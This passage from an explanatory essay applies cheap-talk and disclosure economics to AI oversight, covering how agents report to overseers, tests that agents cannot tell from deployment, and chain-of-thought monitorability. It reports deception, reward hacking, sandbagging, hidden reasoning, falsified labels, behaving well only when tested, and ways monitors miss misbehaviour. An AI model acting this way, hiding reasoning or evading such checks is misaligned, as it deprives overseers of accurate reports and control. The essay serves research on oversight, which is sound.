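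These comparisons assume that the agent already has its information. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Inga Deimen and Dezső Szalay, 2019) examines a further drawback of delegation when the agent must also decide what to find out. An agent that will make the decision learns which action is best for itself and takes it. An agent that has to give advice knows that the overseer will discount information useful only to the agent, so it may gather information that is equally useful to both. A coding agent free to set its own level of review might test only whether a change will merge smoothly, while one that has to convince a reviewer might also look for security faults.

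### Rare and irreversible harm

The case for delegation relies on average squared loss as the measure of harm. Under that measure, a decision that is slightly too lenient counts as a small loss, even if it allows something irreversible. Dessein noted in a 2000 working paper that the benefit of delegation depends on how risk-averse the principal is.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example of how averages can mislead an overseer even without a conflict of interest. A coding agent proposes to restructure a login module. The company gains 430 if the change is sound and loses 840 if it exposes a hidden timing bug. The overseer thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a bug, which gives the change an expected value of +49, so the overseer sees no reason to step in. The agent has found the bug, but asking for oversight costs 100 and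 it expects the overseer to approve the change anyway, so it doesn't ask. If both understood a request for oversight as a sign of danger, the agent would ask and the overseer would stop the change. A single bit of information would be enough, provided the agent sent it in the right case and the overseer acted on it.

In the one-number model, suppose that each of the most dangerous 1 percent of changes does permanent damage unless the action is below 0.03. An agent with b = 0.04 that decides for itself chooses an action between 0.04 and 0.05 for those changes, so the damage always happens. The four-cell report puts them in a cell of their own, and the overseer chooses 0.005, which prevents the damage. Compared with the report, delegation with a cap reduces ordinary losses by 0.0117 per change but allows the damage in one change out of 100. The report is therefore better if the loss from the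 damage is more than about 1.2, which is slightly more than the largest loss otherwise possible in the model.

The overseer could keep most of the benefit of delegation by forbidding some actions near the bottom of the scale. Suppose the agent may choose either 0, the heaviest review, or anything from 0.10 to 0.96. An agent whose change is among the worst 1 percent wants an action below 0.05, which is closer to 0 than to 0.10, so it chooses the heaviest review. Slightly safer changes get a more lenient review than before, and the overseer's ordinary loss rises from 0.0015 to 0.0016.

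This protection depends on the overseer knowing the bias, b. If b is really 0.05, even the agent with the worst possible change has no reason to prefer 0 to 0.10, so the heaviest review is never used. The same error in b would also empty the lowest cell of the four-cell report, so neither arrangement is safe if the overseer's estimate of b could be off by even 0.01.

Delegation becomes less attractive relative to reporting when the agent's aims may be very different from the overseer's. Suppose the agent probably has a bias of 0.04, but there is some chance that it wants every change merged unread. Under delegation, such an agent would always choose the cap of 0.96, giving the overseer an average loss of 0.295. If it had to report, it would always claim the safest cell, and an overseer that kept its usual responses would choose 0.755 and lose 0.148 on average. Delegation is then better only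 if the chance of such an agent is below about 7 percent, even before counting any permanent damage.

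## Do AI systems report as these models predict?

Every result about repeated reports assumes an agent that remembers earlier rounds, expects its present report to affect later payoffs, and gives up something now to protect those payoffs. A language model may not be such an agent. It often starts each session with no memory of the last, many copies of it can work at the same time, and its behaviour changes mainly when its developer retrains it.

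The overseer can partly make up for the agent's missing memory by keeping the record and putting it in the prompt. But the prospect of being distrusted deters an agent only if it cares about that. Suppose a coding agent starts afresh for each change and its session ends with its report. Its discount factor δ is then zero, like that of an agent on its last assignment, unless it cares how the company will treat future sessions.

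Running many copies of an AI system does not by itself weaken the threat of the overseer's distrust. If 100 copies follow the same policy, they gain 100 times b² by lying in a round, and they lose 100 times as much as a single copy would if the overseer then distrusts them all. The condition for honesty stays the same, provided each copy counts the others' losses as its own. If each copy cares only about its own task, the threat does not deter lying, because the distrust comes after that task is over.

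### Repetition in deployment and in training

For a trained model, δ can describe two things. In deployment, it describes how much present reward a fixed model gives up for later reward. A prompt can set this tradeoff, as in the experiment by Arghal and colleagues, or training may leave the model with a tendency to consider later rewards. During training, δ is the weight the developer gives to later rewards in the learning rule, which determines whether a report is reinforced.

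If the developer scores each report separately, this weight is zero. The overseer may distrust the agent for months after a lie, but that distrust never affects the lie's score, so training doesn't discourage it. The developer could instead audit some reports during training and lower the score of any found to be false. A lie gains the agent b², so with an audit rate q and a penalty F, honesty scores better when qF is above b². If b = 0.04 and the developer audits 1 percent of reports, F has to be above 0.16, about twice the loss from having no information.

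The objection that Kivinen and Kuzmics raised against permanent distrust does not apply to a penalty of this kind, because a developer loses nothing by lowering a training score. But the penalty only works on lies that audits expose, and it only shapes what the model does in training. The model may behave differently in deployment if it can tell it apart from training.

### Agents that cannot tell a test from real work

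*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) treats missing memory as a tool for the overseer. In the paper's model, a company doesn't know whether an agent is aligned. It can't punish the agent or restrict its actions, but it can test the agent before deciding whether to deploy it.

When the model is applied to code review, the agent either rates a change honestly or inflates the rating. An aligned agent prefers to be honest. A misaligned agent gains R if it inflates a rating in deployment, loses 1 if it is honest there, and gets 0 if the company never deploys it. Its ratings in tests affect its payoff only by influencing whether the company deploys it.

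If the agent recognises tests, both types behave well in all of them and the company learns nothing. Now suppose that the company resets the agent's memory after every round and makes the tests look like real work. The agent then has to be honest with the same probability p in every round. If the company deploys it only after N honest ratings in N tests, the misaligned agent's expected payoff is

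p^N × (R − (R + 1)p),

which is highest at p = NR/((N + 1)(R + 1)). The table gives the results for R = 9, an agent that gains a lot from a successful lie.

| Tests | Honest in each round | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% |
| 20 | 86% | 5% |
| 50 | 88% | 0.2% |

With more tests, any given round is more likely to be a test, so the agent is honest more often. But it also needs a longer run of honest ratings to pass, and this second effect is always stronger.

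The company could also deploy any agent that is honest in a large enough share of the tests. With R = 9, a misaligned agent is willing to be honest up to 90 percent of the time. If there are many tests and the company requires slightly less than that, the misaligned agent passes and then stays honest in deployment about 90 percent of the time. This may be worth more to the company than screening the agent out, but the company has to commit to the rule in advance. If it would rather deploy an agent it knew to be misaligned than reject it, it would deploy the agent whatever the tests showed, and the agent would have no reason to be honest. Without commitment, the company can do no better than if it deployed only aligned agents.

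Real agents may notice clues about whether a round is a test or real work. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough tests, screening still works if every clue the agent might see also appears in tests with some minimum probability. A clue that appears only in real work, such as live customer data, could defeat the method because the agent could behave well until it saw the clue.

A company can choose the number of tests at random so that even an agent with a full memory is unsure whether it is being tested or deployed. This works only if the company commits to the procedure. Once the agent has passed the largest possible number of tests, it knows that it is in deployment and inflates its rating. Without that commitment, a company that is sceptical about the agent will therefore refuse to deploy it at that point. The same reasoning then applies one round earlier, and so on back to the start.

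The memory reset also only partly resolves the worry from the friend-or-enemy model, where a dishonest agent told the truth about small changes and saved its lie for a large one. An agent without memory can't count rounds, but it can still recognise a high-stakes change. The tests therefore have to include changes that look as important as the real ones.

### Learners that share the overseer's aims

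The agents in that model still understand the rules and choose the best plan. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies an agent that learns only from its rewards, using a simple method called Q-learning. In the simulations, the state takes one of 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1, and the agent keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each combination of state and message. In each round, it sees the state and picks a message, usually one with a high estimate but occasionally one at random. It then observes its payoff and adjusts the estimate. The overseer knows how the agent currently chooses messages, including how often it experiments, and takes the best action given that. In the main version, the learning rule gives no weight to later rounds.

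Suppose first that b = 0. Two calculating players can still be stuck in babbling, but a learning agent gets out of it. If the agent happens to send one message slightly more often for safe changes, the overseer reviews slightly more lightly after that message. Lighter review suits safe changes, so the agent sends the message more often for them and avoids it for dangerous ones.

Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles down, communication with 21 states removes at least 98 percent of the loss that occurs without any information, and that this minimum approaches 100 percent as the states get closer together. In the one-number model, honestly reporting which of seven equal cells contains the number would do about as well. In the simulations, learners that started from babbling removed between 98.0 and 99.5 percent of the loss.

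Although full revelation is best for both parties, learners that started there fell to 98.5 to 99.7 percent of it because the agent sometimes sends random messages as experiments. A report of "most dangerous" may be one of these experiments, so the overseer orders a slightly lighter review than the label suggests. An agent with a fairly dangerous change then gains by claiming that the change is even worse, which makes the overseer discount the alarming labels further. In the worst stable outcome, the four most dangerous states share one label and the four safest share another. The average loss is tiny, but it falls partly on the changes where a reviewer most needs detail.

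When the researchers reduced an unbiased agent's randomness very slowly, it nearly always found full revelation. With a biased agent, however, slow schedules eventually lowered the agent's payoff. A developer that doesn't know whether its agent is biased therefore can't know which schedule is best.

### Learners with a bias

Calvano and colleagues prove that the reports never settle if the bias is larger than half the gap between neighbouring states. With 21 states, that threshold is 0.025. Learning can only settle at an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and they show that none of these, including the partition equilibria, is stable under learning.

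In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the safest changes share one or a few labels with a fixed meaning. Among less safe changes, nearly every state has its own label, but the meanings keep shifting. An agent with a change at 0.30 learns to use the label that used to stand for 0.35, and agents with other changes do the same. The overseer adjusts its reading, the gain disappears, and agents start moving to higher labels again. Eventually the agent hardly ever uses the label that once stood for the most dangerous changes. The overseer then treats that label as a random experiment and responds with a middling action, so the agent starts using it for changes near the middle of the scale.

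On average, both parties did better than in the best one-shot equilibrium. A partition is the most an agent can credibly report when it can no longer gain by changing its reports. This learner keeps changing its reports to pursue a gain, but the overseer adapts before the learner reaches it.

The result therefore depends on who adapts faster. Calvano and colleagues find that it holds when the overseer also has to learn, provided the overseer learns faster than the agent. They suspect that a slower overseer would get less informative reports, and perhaps only babbling. The overseer of a coding agent would need to check reports against the truth often to keep track of what a "5" currently means. This is easier when a deployed model's weights are fixed, because the model can then respond to the overseer's corrections only after its next training run or if they appear in its prompt.

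The overseer in this model does not try to teach the agent. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient overseer could eventually get the reports it wants by penalising unwanted messages, at least if the learning rule gives some weight to later rounds. Such penalties would be the closest counterpart in training to the threats in the repeated game.

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had the overseer learn by trial and error too. They ran 1,000 simulations at each level of bias, with six states and learners without memory. The pairs nearly always settled on an equilibrium with cells. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, it was the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. For smaller biases, they often settled on a less informative one. With six states, full revelation is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but the learners reached it only when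 the bias was nearly zero.

The two studies have conflicting results on whether biased reports stabilize. The reason is uncertain because the studies differ in several ways, including how quickly the overseer adapts and how many states there are. The learners in neither study ended up babbling at biases where a better equilibrium existed.

Condorelli and Furlan also varied the number of labels. When the agent had nine labels for the six states, it learned to avoid the surplus ones, and they made no real difference to the outcome. With only three labels, the pairs tended to settle on the most informative equilibrium that three labels allow. This supports the earlier argument that a rule requiring ten levels gets no more detail than the bias permits.

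But Condorelli and Furlan also found that when low states were the most common, which in code review would mean that most changes were dangerous, the overseer did worse than if it had ignored the reports, while the agent did better than under babbling. They have no convincing explanation, but suspect that the cause involves ties, where the overseer has several equally good actions.

These learners are far simpler than language models. The agent in Calvano and colleagues' simulations is a table of 441 numbers, adjusted over 10 million to 100 million rounds. Its labels have no meaning at the start, whereas a language model has already been trained on the ordinary use of terms like "high risk". The difference in labels may not matter much, because when Calvano and colleagues added a small penalty for departing from the literal number, or some readers who took numbers literally, the same patterns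 appeared and the agents came to use the natural labels.

### What language models reported

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the agent's position in the one-number model. Each prompt gave the exact state, the bias and both parties' payoffs, and asked for a single message. The researchers used five biases and several prompt wordings, with 200 states for each combination, for a total of 39,569 calls. Each call was separate and no overseer replied, so the experiment tests only single reports.

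They measured informativeness by dividing the line into 20 equal bins and calculating how much a message reveals about which bin the state is in. A score of 0 means the message reveals nothing, and 1 means it identifies the bin. The predicted scores in the table are for the most detailed equilibrium.

| Bias | Predicted informativeness | Observed informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
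| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Reports became less informative as the bias grew, as predicted, but they remained far more informative than predicted. The observed scores exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its answers.

The models reported the true number plus their bias instead of grouping states into cells. With b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of s + 0.01. The results were almost the same whether the prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff or stressed honesty.

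Such reports could be strategic, like the first round of shading in the example with ten levels, before the overseer adjusts. They also fit a simpler explanation, that the model just writes down the preferred action given in its prompt. An overseer could distinguish the two by announcing that it will subtract 0.04 from every number. An agent with b = 0.04 that reasons strategically would then add 0.08, while one that just names its preferred action would still add 0.04.

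Such reports are nearly ideal for an overseer that knows the bias, because it can subtract b and learn the state. If it subtracts 0.04 when the bias is really 0.05, its loss is only 0.0001, whereas in the four-cell equilibrium the same mistake left the most alarming report unused. A fine scale is therefore worth having with agents that report this way.

However, the bias in this experiment came from the prompt, and the model had no stake of its own in the action. A bias from training may work differently, and the overseer would first have to find out how large it is. The kind of decision matters too. In the game that Arghal and colleagues studied, where a confident report earned a fee, a model bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks.

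### Models that can work out the partition

In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the eight models how many cells the most detailed equilibrium has. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct cell in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the bias, GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20 to 64 percent. The other four models almost never did. At b = 0.04, the cuts estimated from GPT-5.5's reports were at 0.180 and 0.512, almost exactly the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51.

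These models may have recalled the formula instead of deriving it, since it is standard and very probably in their training data. To check whether they were just following the hint, the researchers gave them a cell count two too high, for which no such equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a cell of the true partition in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 mostly complied and wrote labels such as "Interval 9", so its earlier success doesn't show that it worked out which partitions are possible.

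The reasoning models also understood the incentives. When asked outside the game which action each party wants, they answered correctly for both parties in 41 of 45 cases. But none of them used the equilibrium partition without the hint.

### Why coarse reports would not have paid

Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that coarse reporting would have increased the models' losses, so this result doesn't mean that the models gave up an advantage to be honest. Their simulated reader uses all of a model's messages to estimate the average state behind each one, then acts on that estimate. If the model reports s + b, this reader recovers s, and the model loses b², or 0.0016 for b = 0.04. If the model reports one of the four equilibrium cells, the reader chooses the middle of the cell and the model loses 0.0148, about nine times as much. Giving the models the number of cells increased their own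 losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

Reporting in cells makes sense for an agent only when the overseer expects it. The simulated reader had no such expectation, because the researchers fitted it to the model's reports after they were sent. The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do when vagueness benefits them, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they would test next. That test would require an overseer that adjusts to the model's reports and a model that can respond to those adjustments.

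An error in their analysis also shows how easily an automatic reader can miss the detail in a report. Their preregistered method took the first number in each message as the report. This worked for messages such as "0.64", but it read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, then put both on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-cell partition in 80 percent of its messages, but the software recorded only two cells and an informativeness of 0.17. After the researchers treated intervals, labels and plain numbers separately, the figures were six cells and 0.54.

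They found the mistake by checking the wording of the messages without any fitted model. A different reader, which used only a numerical representation of each message's meaning, failed on the opposite kind of report. It couldn't recover the value of a plain number and classified nearly full revelation as babbling. A company that uses similar software to measure the detail in its agents' reports could make either mistake, so it should compare a sample of the raw reports with the software's readings.

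### How people play the same game

People also reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 laboratory experiment by Cai and Wang in which people played a version of the Crawford and Sobel game. Senders revealed less as the two parties' interests moved apart, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. The language models show both patterns too. Lorè and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, list several later experiments in which senders also revealed more than predicted.

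One explanation economists have tested is limited depth of reasoning, or level-k thinking. If people start from honest reports and work through only a few steps of shading and correction, more information gets through than in equilibrium. The language models' reports of s + b would be a single step of this reasoning.

The evidence on readers is mixed. Lorè and Heydari cite experiments in which readers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives, and another in which readers gave messages too little weight. If an agent adds 0.04 to every number, an overseer who believes the numbers loses 0.0016 per change, while one who subtracts 0.12 out of suspicion loses 0.0064. Too much suspicion can therefore cause a larger loss than too much trust, although both losses are well below the 0.0132 of the four-cell equilibrium.

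People's extra honesty may not last when they interact repeatedly. Wilson and Vespa's participants dealt with each other repeatedly and ended up close to babbling. It would be risky to assume that a language model's openness in single reports carries over to repeated ones.

### Language models in repeated games

A threat of future distrust works only if the agent responds sensibly to what happened before, and small language models often don't. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, 2026) had pairs of models play four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for ten rounds each. In every round both models chose between two actions, and in half of the matches they first exchanged short, non-binding messages. The four models were small by current standards, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

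Without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between the two actions. One of them, Qwen 2.5, changed its action after every round in 92 percent of cases, even in a game where one action has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In most of these matches, both players switched to the same action at the same time. Lorè and colleagues show that two players who each copy the other's last move could never produce this pattern. Such a model isn't weighing a present gain against a later punishment, so it makes little sense to assign it a discount factor.

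Across all models and games, messages reduced the share of rounds after which players changed their action from 64 percent to 19 percent. Both players also chose the cooperative action more often, and their payoffs rose. Messages can thus change what language models do even when they are non-binding and don't directly affect payoffs, though the effect varied widely between models and was reversed in a few settings.

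The players in these games have no private fact to report, so the results are little evidence of how much detail a model would reveal. *The Confidence Game* involves a private fact but lasts only two rounds. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) describes a sales game with several rounds. In each round, the seller privately learns whether its product is good or bad and earns 1 if the buyer buys it, whatever its quality. The seller can tell the truth to build trust or lie to make an immediate sale. This design can test whether a reputation keeps a model honest. Testing how much detail a model reports would require more than two levels of quality and a buyer whose response depends on the level.

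## Do activity logs and reasoning traces avoid the problem of strategic reporting?

The reports discussed so far are in the agent's own words, so the agent can make things up. A coding agent can't forge a test result digitally signed by the test server, although it may be able to leave the result out. Economists call such material hard evidence. In the simplest model, an agent that can withhold evidence but can't forge it ends up showing all of it, however biased the agent is.

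### When silence counts as bad news

A seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it has to reveal everything, because a buyer would assume the worst about anything hidden. Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, credits this argument to Grossman and Milgrom, who each published it in 1981.

Suppose that in code review, a signed test result places every change in one of four equally common grades, with safety levels of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The agent can attach the result or leave it out, and the overseer knows that the agent has it. If the agent never attached results, the overseer would choose the average, 0.5. An agent with a change of the safest grade would then gain by attaching its result, because the overseer would choose 0.875 instead. Once agents with that grade attach their results, a missing result means that the change has one of the other three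 grades, and an agent with the safest of those has the same reason to attach its result.

| Grades that stay silent | Overseer's action after silence | Action if the safest of them shows its result |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Lowest three | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Lowest two | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| Lowest only | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the end, the agent can stay silent only about the most dangerous grade, so the overseer can infer that grade from silence. This holds for any positive bias. If the agent stays silent about several grades, the overseer treats the safest of them as less safe than it is, while the agent wants it treated as slightly safer than it is, so the agent discloses that grade. Cheap talk conveys nothing when the bias is above 0.25, but here the overseer still learns the exact grade.

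The overseer needs to know whether the agent is biased for or against making changes. An overcautious agent would withhold proof that a change is safe, so its silence would be evidence of safety.

### When the agent may have nothing to show

An agent's silence about a test is weaker evidence of bad results if the test server is sometimes down and the agent can't prove that it was. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that a seller who discloses nothing may have no information, so a seller with bad enough news can stay silent and be mistaken for an uninformed one. The paper traces the idea to *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), in which Dye wanted to explain why managers are reluctant to publish earnings forecasts even when publication wouldn't change what the company earns.

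Suppose the agent has no result for 20 percent of changes, regardless of how safe they are, and wants the lightest possible review. It then hides results of the lowest grade. The overseer can't tell hidden results from server failures and so chooses 0.31 when no result is reported, instead of the 0.125 chosen for a lowest-grade result. If the agent has no result for half of the changes, it hides the second-lowest grade too.

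In the one-number model, if the agent has nothing to show with probability q, it hides every result below √q/(1 + √q).

| Chance that the agent has no result | Share of results it hides, starting with the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 41% |

Even rare failures let the agent hide a lot. Cutting the failure rate from 5 percent to 1 percent only halves the share of results that the agent can hide. Having the server record its own failures would help more, because the overseer could then tell which gaps were caused by failures.

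A mildly biased agent hides much less, and it hides different changes. With b = 0.04 and a 5 percent chance that the agent has no result, the overseer chooses about 0.44 when the agent reports nothing. The agent then hides only results between 0.36 and 0.44. It reports the results for the most dangerous changes, because if it stayed silent, the overseer would review those changes far less than even the agent wants.

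### Evidence that proves only part of the story

Hard evidence often narrows down the state without revealing it. Wu shows that such evidence divides the states into groups, and that within each group the parties still rely on cheap talk. These groups come from what the evidence can prove, whereas those in the cheap-talk model come from the conflict of interest.

In Wu's example, a job applicant is unskilled with probability 1/2, a financial analyst with probability 1/4, or an accountant with probability 1/4. The applicant prefers a finance job to an accounting job, and either to no job. The firm gains 1 from a skilled worker in the right department and loses 2 from any other hire. A skilled applicant has a degree, but the degree doesn't show the field.

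The firm would reject an applicant who only talked, because half of all applicants are unskilled. It would also reject one who only showed the degree, because it would put the worker in the wrong department half the time. It may hire an applicant who does both. In the best equilibrium, analysts and accountants all show the degree. Analysts ask for finance, while accountants ask for finance or accounting with equal probability. The firm hires everyone who asks for accounting and half of those who ask for finance, which leaves accountants indifferent between the two requests.

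The one-number model has the same structure. Suppose a signed test shows only whether s is above 0.5. With b = 0.04, the agent can then credibly distinguish three cells within each half, for a total of six, compared with four without the test. This halves the overseer's loss from 0.0132 to 0.0066.

### Five channels from an agent to its overseer

An overseer may have several sources of information about an AI agent's work, some closer to hard evidence than others. One is the reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer.

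| Channel | What the agent can withhold | What it can select | What it can invent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | Any event | Which events to mention, and in how much detail | Work it never did |
| Confidence score | Its grounds for the number | The level it states | A confidence it doesn't have |
| Self-report of rule-breaking | Any breach | Which breaches to admit | An innocent explanation |
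| Reasoning trace | Reasoning it can do without writing | Which steps to write down, and in what words | Reasons that didn't lead to the action |
| Log kept by software outside its control | Its reasons, and anything the log doesn't cover | Which actions to take | Actions staged to look harmless, but not log entries |

The first three are cheap talk unless audits or training penalise false statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success among the most common kinds of misbehaviour, which are usually minor. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, redo the last step of 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour of all kinds in 13.6 percent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 percent of Sol's.

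An outside log comes closest to hard evidence, and in one way it is even better, because the agent doesn't decide whether the overseer sees it. But it is still partial evidence. It can prove that the agent skipped a test but not why, so the agent's explanation remains cheap talk. A log also has to be running and cover the right activity. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been switched on.

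It is less clear whether reasoning traces avoid the problem. A model can write anything in a trace, as it can in a summary. But if it needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, leaving out the incriminating steps may make it fail. This risk acts like a penalty for lying, and it shrinks as models learn to solve more problems without writing anything down.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a readable trace can mislead. The model may have settled on its answer first and then written a justification. It may need to write at length in order to compute the answer, while the words don't describe the computation. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choices that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. Each calls for its own test:

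- Give the model a hint that changes its answer, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.
- Alter the trace and check whether the answer changes as it should.
- Reword the trace without changing its meaning, and check whether the model's performance drops.

### How much reasoning traces reveal

OpenAI tests its models with a suite that Guan and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* in December 2025. A model performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. In some tasks, the monitor has to determine whether a planted hint changed the model's answer. In others, it has to identify the steps the model took, for example in a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. In a third group, it has to identify a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of positive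 cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it doesn't flag, so flagging everything gives a monitor no advantage.

Guan and colleagues found that longer traces generally make misbehaviour easier to detect, and the pattern held when OpenAI tested Astra. Monitors that could read the trace also did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. More detail therefore helps the overseer in this setting.

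But Astra's traces revealed less than those of GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths. Monitors that saw both the trace and the actions also did worse with Astra overall. Most of the decline came from short traces, including many that were empty or nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, but it persisted in two of the test environments. In those two, the planted change influenced Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons in its traces that looked independent of the change. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI notes that Astra's wording need not be deliberate concealment.

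Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but this is only limited evidence that logs can make up for weaker traces. Part of the gain was real, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted hint more often. In one environment, however, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a forbidden data transfer, and in two others the difference came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

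How far a log can replace a trace depends on the type of misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading a trace. But if a model deliberately does badly on a safety test, its actions look the same as those of a model that lacks the ability.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra acknowledges that monitorability fell, but adds that the evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to do so. In other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. But that set of tasks is now much larger. Monitorability also fell in ordinary tests, where nobody asked Astra to evade anything, but this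 doesn't require any intention to hide, since a trace can become less informative just because the model needs to write less.

OpenAI also tests whether models can control their reasoning traces. Each test pairs a problem with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain keywords or write only in lowercase. OpenAI had reported earlier that reasoning models struggled to follow such instructions. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, word fragments), Astra followed the instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this ability won't necessarily use it to mislead anyone, but its trace is closer to a message the model chooses.

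Other developers reported milder results. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its traces slightly more than Claude Mythos Preview could, using the prompt that worked best. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but found its traces legible and informative. After accounting for length, it found that Argon had no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro. These companies use different tests, so the results don't show which model has the most informative traces.

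Nobody has established why Astra's traces became less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes two proposed explanations. One is that more capable models make fewer mistakes, so they need less text to correct them. The other is that Astra may use a looped design, which applies the same layers repeatedly to allow more computation per token. OpenAI hasn't clearly confirmed that Astra uses this design, and it is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in control. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, had warned that models reasoning in internal states instead of text would limit what overseers can see, even if training put no pressure on the traces.

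### How training can spoil a trace

If developers reward a model for how its reasoning trace looks, the trace becomes another strategic message. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that models trained under strong direct supervision of their traces can learn to hide their intentions while continuing to misbehave. Before such training, a model planning to cheat on a task would often say so openly, for example by writing "Let's hack".

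OpenAI therefore says it avoids letting automated graders score traces during reinforcement learning, but graders have accidentally scored the traces of some of its recent models. OpenAI's analysis made it less worried about those particular cases, though it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make traces less useful. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the analysis.

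Keeping graders from seeing reasoning traces isn't enough to keep the traces monitorable if the reward for the output is wrong. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on the same tasks, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward, neither of which depended on the trace. The flawed rewards favoured answers that exceeded a stated word limit, judgements that preferred one company's model over another's, and code that passed some tests but not all.

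Models trained with flawed rewards learned to exploit them in at least 59 percent of coding runs and at least 93 percent of runs on the other two tasks. A monitor that read the task and the trace flagged only 18 percent of the runs with exploits. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote as much as three times the limit. Training had changed what they did, but they mostly reasoned about what the prompt asked for.

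The monitor in this experiment couldn't see the output. An overseer who could see it could have caught every breach of the word limit by counting words. The result shows how little the traces revealed on their own, and an overseer who also has a log or the finished work might do much better. The tasks also set the reward directly against the instructions, which may be more extreme than the flaws in ordinary training.

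Yan and Hewitt found a way to recover much of the missing information. They showed a language model examples of runs with high and low rewards and asked it to guess what the reward favoured. They then put its guess in the prompt during training. The trained models began to write down the real objective, for example that they needed to produce a buggy solution. The monitorability score rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method does not require knowing the flaw in advance, and it still does not grade the trace.

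### Asking the agent to confess

Developers can also train models to report their own misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work OpenAI published in December 2025, in which Joglekar and colleagues had a model write a separate confession after its main answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model had done the task. Few cases of misbehaviour went unreported.

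Because a false confession can't improve the score for the main answer, even a small training penalty is enough to discourage it. This works only while the separation lasts. A developer who later lowers the task reward whenever a model confesses, or discards models that confess often, penalises honesty again. The grader also has to recognise false confessions, which is hardest for the breaches the overseer most needs to hear about.

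Li and colleagues trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The models then also admitted hidden harmful objectives in tests designed to make them conceal those objectives. *Split Personality Training* trains a small add-on to the model to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the model does its main task, so training it can't change how the model does that task, whereas the other two methods adjust the same weights that produce the main answer.

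Without such training, asking directly doesn't always get the truth. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, had it label data in a simulated research project. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or failed to correct them. Apollo considered the low rates weak evidence of good behaviour, partly because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

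### When every statement is true

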